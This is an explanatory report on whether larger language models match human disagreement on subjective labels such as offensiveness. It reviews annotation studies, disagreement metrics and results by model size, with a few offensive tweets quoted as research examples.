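# Whether larger language models capture human disagreement on subjective labels

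## What subjective labels are and what it means to capture disagreement

A subjective label is one, such as "offensive", on which careful people can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text, collect such labels by showing each item to several people, called annotators, and recording every answer. Researchers and online platforms increasingly also use large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to assign these labels. Larger models do better on many tasks that have a right answer, but it is less clear what "better" should mean when the people a model ought to match disagree.

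Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected 10,753 tweets and had five American annotators label each one. One tweet, which they lightly reworded to hide its author, reads "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter". Three annotators called it offensive and two did not. Datasets usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, keeping only the label that most annotators chose (the majority label). This tweet would then have the same label as "Crazy idiots. This is batshit bullshit", which all five annotators called offensive. Keeping only the majority label loses the label distribution (also called a soft label), which is the share of annotators who chose each label, 60% offensive and 40% not offensive for the first tweet. An item is clear-cut if all or nearly all annotators chose the same label, and contested if a large minority chose another one, as with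 the first tweet.

Majority voting is reasonable when an item has a clear correct answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, grant that if nearly all annotators agree on such an item, the rest were probably not paying attention. But dissenters sometimes have a reason to disagree. For example, a post may demean a group that only a few of the annotators belong to. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these annotators are well placed to judge the harm, because it affects them and they have encountered it before. Since they are outnumbered, a majority vote discards their judgment. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe how voting can also produce contradictory labels, even if every annotator is consistent. This happens when two sentences contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, and most of one set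 find the phrase offensive while most of the other set do not.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Crowdworkers earn more by answering quickly, and a few answer without reading. As a check, every batch of five in the tweet collection included a hidden tweet with a known answer. The batch was discarded if the worker got that tweet wrong, and workers whose accuracy on these checks fell below 70% were removed.

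Other disagreement arises because a text has more than one reading. Common sources of this ambiguity are sarcasm, rhetorical questions, and words like "this" or "them" that refer to an earlier message the annotator never saw. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text alone. Annotators can also disagree because the instructions are incomplete. In "Berlin decided ...", they could reasonably label "Berlin" as a place or an organisation if the guidelines do not mention cities that stand for governments.

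People can also understand a text the same way and still judge it differently because their values or experience differ. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity than others did in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. Adding context or clarifying the wording would not remove these differences.

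In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist reviewed 1,518 tweets from the same collection on which the annotators had split 3 to 2. The linguist attributed 996 of the splits (66%) to subjectivity, which covers personal bias and differing reactions to swearing or threats. Another 302 were attributed to ambiguity, 218 to missing information and only two to sloppy work. These counts are one linguist's best guesses about why strangers disagreed, and about 40% of all the tweets in the exercise were assigned more than one cause. A second linguist reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59). Quality checks also helped keep the number of sloppy answers low, and a cheaper dataset would probably have more of them.

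A more direct test is to ask the same person twice. If an answer expresses a settled value, it should stay the same. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 annotators label 50 tweets twice, two weeks apart, using tweets that had divided earlier annotators on offensiveness. They repeated their own label 74% of the time, only slightly more often than any two of them agreed with each other (68%). The study is small, but its results make it hard to treat every dissenting label as a considered point of view. Two researchers also could not reliably classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, with an agreement score of 0.26 on the offensive-language items.

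Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these causes in one statistical model. They write the answer that annotator *i* would stand by for item *j* as μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, where μ<sub>j</sub> is the population's shared interpretation and δ<sub>ij</sub> is the annotator's lasting departure from it. The label the annotator actually gives also depends on the item's ambiguity, the annotator's general habits and passing lapses such as tiredness. In one of their examples, two annotators each judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says "offensive" both times and the other says "not offensive" both times, which is a stable difference between people. In another example, both annotators change their answer about "Oh, that's just perfect" from one occasion to the next, because it is unclear whether the speaker is sincere.

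In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) separate systematic variation, which has structure a model can learn, from random variation, which has none. A model might infer from the text that an item is ambiguous, or use information about an annotator to predict how that person will react, but it cannot predict that an annotator was tired. Most datasets hold one answer per person per item, so the two kinds of variation are mixed together in the data.

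### Four things that "capturing disagreement" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least four abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

1. Matching the majority label. For the Black Lives Matter tweet, the model answers "offensive". Studies usually report accuracy or the F1 score, which combines how many of the model's "offensive" verdicts are right with how many of the offensive items it finds.
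2. Telling which items people dispute. The model marks this tweet as contested and the "crazy idiots" tweet as clear-cut, whatever label it gives to either.
3. Predicting the share of people who choose each label. The model answers that 60% of annotators would say "offensive".
4. Predicting which people choose which label. The model identifies the three annotators who said "offensive" and the two who did not.

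A recent competition tested the last two abilities separately. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, asked teams to predict the label distribution in one task and the labels of individual annotators in another. In one item from their sarcasm data, someone answers a friend's "hi!" with "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of that reply on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the distribution is half for 1, a quarter for 2 and a quarter for 3. A system that outputs those shares gets a perfect score on the distribution even if it cannot predict which annotator gave the 3.

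Anyone who could predict every annotator's answer could add up the answers to get the share who chose each label, and those shares would show both the majority label and the degree of disagreement. Two of the competing teams built their distributions this way. Knowing only the majority label is not enough to work out the shares, the degree of disagreement, or the individual answers.

### Measuring the match

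For a yes/no label the mathematics is short. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, define the human share *p* of an item as the number of annotators who said "yes" divided by the number who answered. The variance of the human answers is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split; a 4 to 1 split gives 0.16 and a 3 to 2 split 0.24. Let *q* be the share of "yes" answers that the model predicts. Two measures then compare *p* with *q*:

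- The distribution gap is |*p* − *q*|, averaged over all items. Zero is a perfect match. It measures the ability to predict shares.
- The variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*). It is 1 when the model's predicted spread rises and falls exactly in line with the human spread, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. It measures the ability to tell which items people dispute.

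Suppose ten people judge a post and six call it offensive. Model A always outputs "offensive". Model B predicts that 60% of people would call the post offensive, and model C predicts 40%.

| | Share saying "offensive" | Majority label | Distribution gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0.6 | offensive | | 0.24 |
| Model A | 1.0 | offensive | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.6 | offensive | 0 | 0.24 |
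| Model C | 0.4 | not offensive | 0.2 | 0.24 |

Models A and B both match the majority, so a test of majority labels scores them equally, even though A's answer doesn't reflect the four dissenters at all. Model C gets the majority wrong, yet its gap is half of model A's. Its variance also exactly equals the human variance, because *p*(1 − *p*) measures how divided people are regardless of which side is larger, and so is the same for 0.4 as for 0.6.

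The variance correlation needs many items, and a model can have a smaller average gap than another model but a worse correlation. Ni and colleagues give an example in which the human shares on two posts are 0.33 and 0.40. One model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, and a second predicts 0.15 and 0.40. The first model has the smaller average gap (0.07 against 0.09), but it puts the posts in the wrong order, so anyone using it to find the more disputed post would pick the wrong one. A model can also get the order right while its shares are all too low. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore miss one of these errors. The human share is also an estimate, since another five annotators might have split differently.

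Both measures differ from calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ni and colleagues point out that if 60% of people chose the majority label and a model predicts that label with 100% confidence, the model is right and its calibration error on that item is zero. But as a prediction of the share of people who chose that label, 100% is 40 percentage points too high.

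### Models, and how to get a distribution out of them

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers give it in billions (B). Ni and colleagues tested five sizes from 8B to 671B, but models in such comparisons rarely differ only in size. Their 70B model is from Meta's Llama family and their 671B model is from DeepSeek, so the two differ in training as well as size.

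The kind of training matters too. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers human raters like. Some developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. This produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Tasks with one correct answer don't reward a model for accounting for possible disagreement, so whether this training helps or hurts on contested items remains an open question.

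Researchers have three main ways to get a distribution of answers from a model, whereas a person asked for an opinion gives one answer.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes anything. If the question offers A for "offensive" and B for "not offensive", the researcher takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes, based on earlier studies, that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinions are.

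A sampled distribution comes from asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Ni and colleagues asked ten times per item, with the model's randomness set high enough for the answers to vary. With only ten draws, a model that outputs "offensive" with probability 0.6 on each draw will produce a majority for "not offensive" about one time in six. A deeper problem is that Ni and colleagues asked for the label that people would most likely choose. A model with perfect information about a 60 to 40 split should then answer "offensive" all ten times, which gives it the same gap of 0.4 as model A.

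A stated distribution is the model's direct estimate, in words or numbers, of the share of people who would choose each label. Getting one takes a single question and no counting of answers, but the model might not choose labels in those proportions if sampled repeatedly.

The three methods can give different results for the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told the model the probability of heads, so it had nothing to estimate, and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated figure. When the model instead wrote the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips, the result was much closer. A poor score can therefore come from the method of asking, and a comparison of large and small models means little unless it uses the same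 method for both.

### Moderation and the replacement of annotators

These distinctions have their most immediate consequences in content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Meta aimed to hand more than 90% of its review workload for certain content formats to language models by the end of 2026. By November, Meta employees were complaining that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Both sides could be right, because counting mistakes requires a correct answer for every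 post, and on a contested post that answer depends on whose judgement the company has adopted as its standard. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research to guide platforms on using these models without harming free expression.

A model that could recognise contested posts would be useful even if it could not settle them. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues both propose that platforms send a post to a human moderator when the predicted variance is high. The model must then be able to tell which posts people dispute, and a high score on majority labels does not show that it can.

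Researchers face a similar choice, because a model is far cheaper than a panel of annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a human coder whose labels it had set aside. In the studies where human coders agreed relatively well with one another, the models' average agreement with that person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper attributes much of the shortfall to the texts and instructions, since the models disagreed with the human coder mainly where people also disagreed with each other. That is a reasonable argument for replacing one competent coder with a model, but not for replacing a panel, whose labels also show where people disagree. If a researcher replaces five annotators with one label from one model, the dataset no longer shows which items were contested, and anyone who later trains or tests a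 system on it cannot recover the split.

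## The view that larger models come closer to human judgement

The argument for larger models is that a model trained to predict text has to predict what many different people would write, including those who take offence at a remark and those who defend it. A larger model can retain more detail about how people differ, such as which communities use a slur affectionately among themselves. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, suggests that models acquire implicit knowledge of human values from training text that reflects many ethical perspectives. If so, the match with human judgement should improve with size, as many other abilities do.

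### Predicting how a group's answers divide

The broadest test is the benchmark *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 existing datasets of human answers and tests 45 models, with reported sizes from 0.5B to 405B. The tasks include rating jokes, describing one's own personality, deciding whom a driverless car should spare and answering political surveys. One dataset, DICES, contains people's ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, a task close to labelling posts as offensive. The participants come from more than 130 countries.

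Each prompt described the people who had answered the question, for example as American workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state a distribution of answers for that group, but used token probabilities for base models. They used different methods because token probabilities gave the instruction-tuned models much worse scores, often far below zero.

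The score for one question is

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*))

where

- *P* is the distribution of human answers;
- *Q* is the distribution the model predicts;
- *U* is the uniform distribution, which gives every option an equal share;
- TVD is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares. For a yes/no question it equals the distribution gap |*p* − *q*|.

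A score of 100 is a perfect match, 0 means the model did no better than equal shares, and a negative score means it did worse. Suppose nine out of ten people call a post offensive. With equal shares the figure would be 50%, so TVD(*P*, *U*) is 0.4. A model that predicts 80% is off by 0.1 and scores 75, while one that predicts 40% is off by 0.5 and scores −25.

When people split evenly, TVD(*P*, *U*) is zero and the formula is undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average of TVD(*P*, *U*) over all questions in the same dataset, and a model's final score is the average over all questions. If the dataset average is 0.3, a model that predicts equal shares scores 67 on a post that splits people 60 to 40, but −67 on a post that everyone calls offensive. A model needs no knowledge to do well on the contested post, so most of the room for improvement is on clear-cut ones. A rising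 overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved on contested items.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.80. Its predicted shares were off by 0.191 on average, compared with 0.348 for a prediction of equal shares. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 34.52. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. The newest models tested date from April 2025, so 40.80 reflects the state of the art in spring 2025, and later models could score higher.

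### What each increase in size buys

Within most model families, the larger versions scored higher:

| Family | SimBench score at each size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 8B: −0.15; 70B: 16.56; 405B: 28.40 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 3B: −12.04; 7B: 6.36; 14B: 20.75; 32B: 23.76; 72B: 27.61 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 7B: −21.36; 13B: 9.59; 32B: 18.32 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 4B: −1.91; 12B: 18.62; 27B: 18.33 |
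| Qwen2.5, base | 0.5B: −3.00; 3B: 8.84; 7B: 8.75; 14B: 11.92; 32B: 12.27; 72B: 13.34 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 4.12; 70B: 1.21 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that multiplying model size by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. The instruction-tuned Llama models fit this well, gaining between 15 and 18 points per tenfold increase in size both from 8B to 70B and from 70B to 405B. If the trend continued, a model of the same kind with about 4,000B parameters would score in the mid-40s.

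In other families, scores rise less steadily with size. The instruction-tuned Qwen models gain 14 points between 7B and 14B, but only 7 more by 72B. They still gain far more from size than the base Qwen models, so the effect of size depends on training. Gemma 12B and 27B are statistically tied. The base version of Llama 70B scores below the 8B version, though Hu and colleagues compressed the 70B model more heavily to run it. In a check on another Llama model, that level of compression increased the average error by 0.01, which is more than the gap between the 8B and 70B scores.

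Larger models might do better partly because they know more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, and the correlation does not show that knowledge causes better predictions, but the results fit the idea that predicting people's answers depends more on knowledge of the world than on problem-solving skill.

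A sceptic could object that larger models also memorise more, and may have been trained on the survey results. Hu and colleagues answer that researchers distribute nearly all of this data as statistical files that web crawlers cannot read as text. They add that the best models score only about 60 on American opinion surveys, the data most likely to have leaked. Both points make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but models may still have been trained on news reports about the same surveys.

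The scores also vary widely by task. The top five models did best on standard opinion surveys and less well on moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. On joke ratings, they often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Joke ratings are highly subjective, so a rising average across 20 datasets doesn't guarantee progress on every subjective label.

Takemoto covers a single kind of judgement, but with a wider range of sizes: 75 model configurations from 0.27B to 1,000B. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, so a model tested with and without extended reasoning counts twice. The test uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors:

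- age, gender, fitness and social status;
- whether the lives at stake are human or those of pets;
- how many lives there are on each side;
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians;
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally;
- whether the car has to swerve.

Each model judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. For each factor, Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effect, which is how much the chance of being spared changes when only that factor changes. If people spare the younger person 60% of the time and the older person 40% of the time, the effect of youth is 0.2. This gives nine effects for each model and nine for the human participants as a whole. Takemoto squared the nine differences between the model's effects and the human ones, added them and took the square root to get *D*, the distance between the model and average human preferences.

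This distance fell as size grew, following the power law

*D* = *c* × *N*<sup>−0.10</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Multiplying *N* by 10 multiplies *D* by 10<sup>−0.10</sup>, or 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Halving *D* requires *N* to grow by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and moving it by that much in either direction changes the factor to about 550 or 2,200. Even from the smallest model in the study to the largest, which is about 3,700 times as big, the formula predicts a cut of only 56%.

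The improvement with size is therefore consistent but slow. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.50), and the larger models cluster more tightly around the fitted line than the smaller ones. A logarithmic curve fits almost as well (*R*² = 0.47), so the data do not show what would happen at sizes beyond those tested.

Larger models also tend to be newer, and newer models might be better for other reasons. Takemoto controlled for model family and release date in a statistical model. The effect of size remained, with an exponent of 0.12, and release date added nothing. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from size rather than general progress, although 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for gradual improvements to show up. Extended reasoning also helped, mostly in the smaller models.

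Two features of the data weaken the result. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' sizes, so Takemoto used estimates from the literature, and errors in those estimates could change the slope. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, whose sizes are public, mostly show the same downward trend, which eases the first concern. The human reference also comes mainly from participants in Western countries, so a model could move closer to their average while moving away from the preferences of people elsewhere.

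A more basic limitation is that *D* compares averages over thousands of dilemmas. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of the younger person in each of ten dilemmas. A model that always spares the younger person in six of them and the older person in the other four has the same average effect of youth, 0.2. Yet it doesn't reproduce the 60 to 40 split in any of them, and its distribution gap averages 0.48. A small *D* therefore shows that a model weighs the nine factors much as people do on average, but not that it can predict how divided people are about a particular dilemma. SimBench does compare shares question by question, and its moral dilemmas are among the tasks on which the top models did less well.

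### Agreeing with one person at a time

A model might also replace a single human coder. When people disagree, the fair standard is whether a model agrees with a person about as often as another person would. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* applied this standard to labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task is a yes/no question about a text, such as whether it contains negative campaigning or concerns gun control. The researchers drew 100 texts from each study and wrote codebooks, which define each category and give rules for applying it. Three doctoral students in political science, who are also the paper's authors, labelled all the texts without discussing them. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The oldest model was Mistral 7B (May 2024) and the newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

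The main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The paper splits the tasks into seven where the human coders agreed relatively well (alpha above 0.4) and seven where they did not.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
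| Alpha between models and human coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models when all three coders agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement fell on the less reliable tasks. The models' agreement also dropped on contested texts, but people do no better there. When two coders disagree about a yes/no label, exactly one of them matches the third, so one picked at random would match the third half of the time. The models' figure of 0.66 is higher than that, perhaps because they tend to give the more common answer.

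The last two rows of the table measure how much the 13 models disagreed with one another, using 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered "yes". This is twice the variance used for human answers, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. The value for texts that divided people, 0.250, is about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce, while the value for the other texts, 0.075, is less than one dissenter would produce. The models thus disagreed about three times as much on texts that also divided people. The paper recommends running several models as a cheap way to find contested texts, and sending the ones they disagree on to a human. This signal comes from a group of models with different designs and training, so it doesn't show that any one of them, large or small, can recognise a contested text.

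The 165 US crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, by 14 percentage points on the same measure. But they agreed with the three coders less than the models did, which the paper attributes to the workers' weaker incentives to pay attention. The models therefore resembled careful graduate students more than they resembled the crowd workers who supply the labels in many datasets.

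These results are stronger evidence that models can match human coders than that size is the reason. Only Mistral 7B performed clearly worse than the others, and it is the oldest of the 13 models as well as one of the smallest. Llama 3.1 8B, released two months later, fell within the same range as the rest. The paper reports that recent medium and large models performed similarly, and that open models performed about as well as closed ones. On these tasks, size seems to matter up to a fairly low threshold but not much beyond it.

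Model size, or the general ability that comes with it, mattered more when the instructions were longer. For one task, on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than before, possibly because they could not apply the more complex rules consistently.

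These tasks also differ from labelling offensive language because much of the disagreement was about what the rule meant, and clearer instructions removed it. By contrast, the linguist who reviewed contested tweets attributed most of the splits to subjectivity, which a more precise definition of offensiveness would not remove. One of the 14 tasks may have a similar problem. When the coders judged whether a text used emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance, so matching human agreement on that task is a low bar.

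### Hate speech in context

Hate speech is a harder case for the view, because the verdict can depend on who wrote the post, as with reclaimed slurs, which members of a marginalised group use among themselves. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) tested whether models take this into account. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an item at random to measure the effect of each one. Multimodal models, which process images as well as text, were shown screenshots of simulated posts. The details come from a follow-up, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2025, last updated in November 2026). The posts varied in the slur they used (if any), swearing, topic, replies, number of likes, and the author's apparent race and gender, giving 210,000 combinations. Each of 1,854 American adults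 saw 15 pairs and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy taken from X.

The original experiment found that larger, more advanced models made context-sensitive judgements closely aligned with those of the human participants. Biases related to the author's identity and to particular words remained, especially in smaller models. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier paper on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, found that the model's decisions aligned with people's particularly well on reclaimed slurs. This is the most direct support for the size view on a label that people dispute. However, a conjoint experiment, like Takemoto's distance, mainly compares how strongly each feature influences decisions on average.

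The follow-up also reports how often six reasoning models chose the same post as the person who saw the pair. The rate ranged from 68.5% of pairs for Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL 16B (June 2025) to 80.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025). The models agreed with people in 84 to 97% of pairs when the slurs in the two posts differed most in offensiveness, but in only 49 to 60% when both posts contained the same slur, which is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Since only one person judged each pair, the data cannot show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the models did.

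The models' sizes are also hard to compare. Google, OpenAI and xAI do not disclose the sizes of the three closed models. Among the open ones, Qwen 3.5 9B (March 2026) chose the post with the worse slur in at least 98% of pairs where the slurs were well apart in severity. Kimi-VL 16B and Gemma 4 26B (April 2026) did so less often, because they tended to pick whichever post came first. Qwen, which did best, is the smallest of the three by total parameters but the largest by parameters used for each token. It uses all 9B, while Kimi-VL and Gemma are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3B and 3.8B.

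Davidson also measured effort, using decision time for people and reasoning length for models. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Averaged over the 28 possible combinations of slurs, reasoning length correlated with human decision time at 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because individual response times are noisy. The models therefore wrote more about the kinds of pairs that people found hard, and the three small open models tracked human decision times at least as closely as the large closed ones. People can hesitate and still reach the same answer, so decision time does not directly measure disagreement.

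Other evidence on hate speech gives less support to this view. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (2026) compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with human ratings on ten attributes. All the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's on explicit behaviour, such as whether a text insults or humiliates someone. On more evaluative attributes (respect, sentiment and hate speech itself), their ratings tended to run in the opposite direction to people's. This reversal was regular enough that the models may have misread the rating scales, but it appeared in the larger versions as well as the smaller ones.

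## The view that size helps mainly where people agree

A second group of findings suggests that larger models match people better on average, but that most of the improvement comes on clear-cut items. The early evidence comes from models far smaller than today's. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 answers to each of 4,645 questions about everyday sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The larger versions of three language models chose the majority answer more often than the smaller ones, but on one of the three sets of questions they were worse at predicting the share of people who chose each answer. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested models on the 100 most disputed questions. As Google's Flan-T5 grew from 0.78B to 11B parameters, its accuracy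 on these questions rose from 44% to 52%, but the total variation distance between its predicted shares and the human shares also rose, from 0.32 to 0.36.

### Offensive tweets at three levels of agreement

The MD-Agreement dataset described earlier contains 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US presidential election and racial justice, each labelled by five Americans. According to *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), classifiers from 2021 reached an F1 of about 0.91 on tweets where all five annotators agreed, but only 0.62 where they split 3 to 2.

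Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, repeated the comparison with 12 large language models. All five annotators agreed on 4,535 of the tweets, four agreed on 3,156, and only three agreed on 3,062. The majority labelled 19% of the unanimous tweets offensive, compared with 35% of the 4 to 1 tweets and 45% of the 3 to 2 tweets.

Lu and colleagues gave the models a definition of offensive language and asked for a yes or no answer, without any labelled examples. Where a model allowed it, they set the randomness to zero so that the model gave its most probable answer. Three open model families, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mixtral, came in two sizes. The two Mixtral models each combine eight expert networks, of about 7B parameters in the smaller model and 22B in the larger.

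| | Accuracy, 5–0 | Accuracy, 4–1 | Accuracy, 3–2 | F1, 5–0 | F1, 4–1 | F1, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.56 | 68.22 | 55.19 | 70.72 | 66.06 | 61.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.40 | 74.46 | 58.03 | 81.36 | 71.96 | 64.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.34 | 66.92 | 54.31 | 72.02 | 67.25 | 64.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.74 | 68.41 | 57.12 | 70.92 | 67.36 | 63.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.27 | 67.14 | 56.76 | 67.58 | 66.32 | 63.63 |
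| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.12 | 69.93 | 56.86 | 74.27 | 68.21 | 63.44 |
| Always "not offensive" | 80.90 | 64.73 | 54.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "offensive" | 19.10 | 35.27 | 45.36 | 32.07 | 52.14 | 62.41 |

The last two rows follow from the label counts. They show what a program would score if it gave every tweet the same answer.

Lu and colleagues' main example is Llama 3. Going from 8B to 70B parameters adds 10.64 points of F1 on unanimous tweets, 5.90 on 4 to 1 tweets and only 3.11 on 3 to 2 tweets. The contrast is milder for accuracy, which rises by 5.84, 6.24 and 2.84 points. That gain is as large on 4 to 1 tweets as on unanimous ones, and shrinks only where the annotators were almost evenly divided. The larger model makes 40% fewer mistakes on unanimous tweets but only 6% fewer on 3 to 2 tweets.

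Accuracy, F1 and the label counts together also show which mistakes the larger model avoided. On the unanimous tweets, the 8B model wrongly flagged about 580 harmless tweets as offensive and the 70B model about 375. On the tweets where annotators split 3 to 2, the 8B model flagged about 1,070 of the 1,673 harmless ones and the 70B model about 1,060. Almost all of the improvement on these split tweets came from catching about 75 more of those that a majority had called offensive.

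The Mixtral results support the view more strongly. The larger version is 4.85 points more accurate than the smaller one on unanimous tweets, but only 0.10 points more accurate on tweets with a 3 to 2 split, where its F1 is slightly lower.

The Qwen pair is the exception among the three pairs, so the pattern is a tendency rather than a rule. The 72B model's accuracy is 0.60 points lower than the 7B model's on unanimous tweets and 2.81 points higher on 3 to 2 tweets, so by this measure it gains more where people disagree. Its F1 on the 3 to 2 tweets nonetheless drops by 0.30, because it labels fewer of them offensive. It wrongly flags about 180 fewer harmless tweets but misses about 90 more offensive ones. Accuracy counts both changes equally, whereas F1 ignores harmless tweets that are correctly labeled.

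On contested tweets, where annotators split 3 to 2, the accuracy of all 12 models, including closed ones such as GPT-4o, falls between 53.89% and 60.03%. A program that always answers "not offensive" gets 54.64%. On unanimous tweets, accuracy ranges from 78.99% to 93.96%, so the gap between the best and worst models is about 15 points there and only about 6 on contested tweets. F1 is even less informative on the contested tweets. A program that always answers "offensive" scores 62.41, which is higher than Llama 3 8B and within two points of the best open model. GPT-4o has one of the highest accuracies on these tweets but the lowest F1, 57.06, because it labels fewer of them offensive.

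Lu and colleagues also found that the models tend to answer "offensive" when people disagree. On tweets that three annotators had called harmless and two offensive, they report an accuracy of 45.77%, which is worse than a coin flip. The tendency persists in larger models, since the published scores imply that those in all three open families flagged between 63% and 65% of these tweets. A platform that relied on such a model would take down many posts that most people would leave up. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its definition of offensive language includes profanity, and a model that applies the definition literally will flag a friendly tweet that contains a swear word.

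Two of the misjudged tweets suggest why size might help with some items and not others. In the first, the writer asks why the mayor of Minneapolis looks like "a more Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Four of the five annotators found it offensive. GPT-4o also labeled it offensive, but Llama 3 did not. Lu and colleagues attribute this to missing background knowledge, since "soy" is used to mock a man as weak. Larger models tend to have more knowledge of this kind. The second tweet reads "This is Amerikkka! #blacklivesmatter". The annotators labeled it not offensive by 3 to 2, but both models labeled it offensive. It is less clear what knowledge would help a larger model here, because annotators who all understood the reference to the Ku Klux Klan could still disagree about whether it offends.

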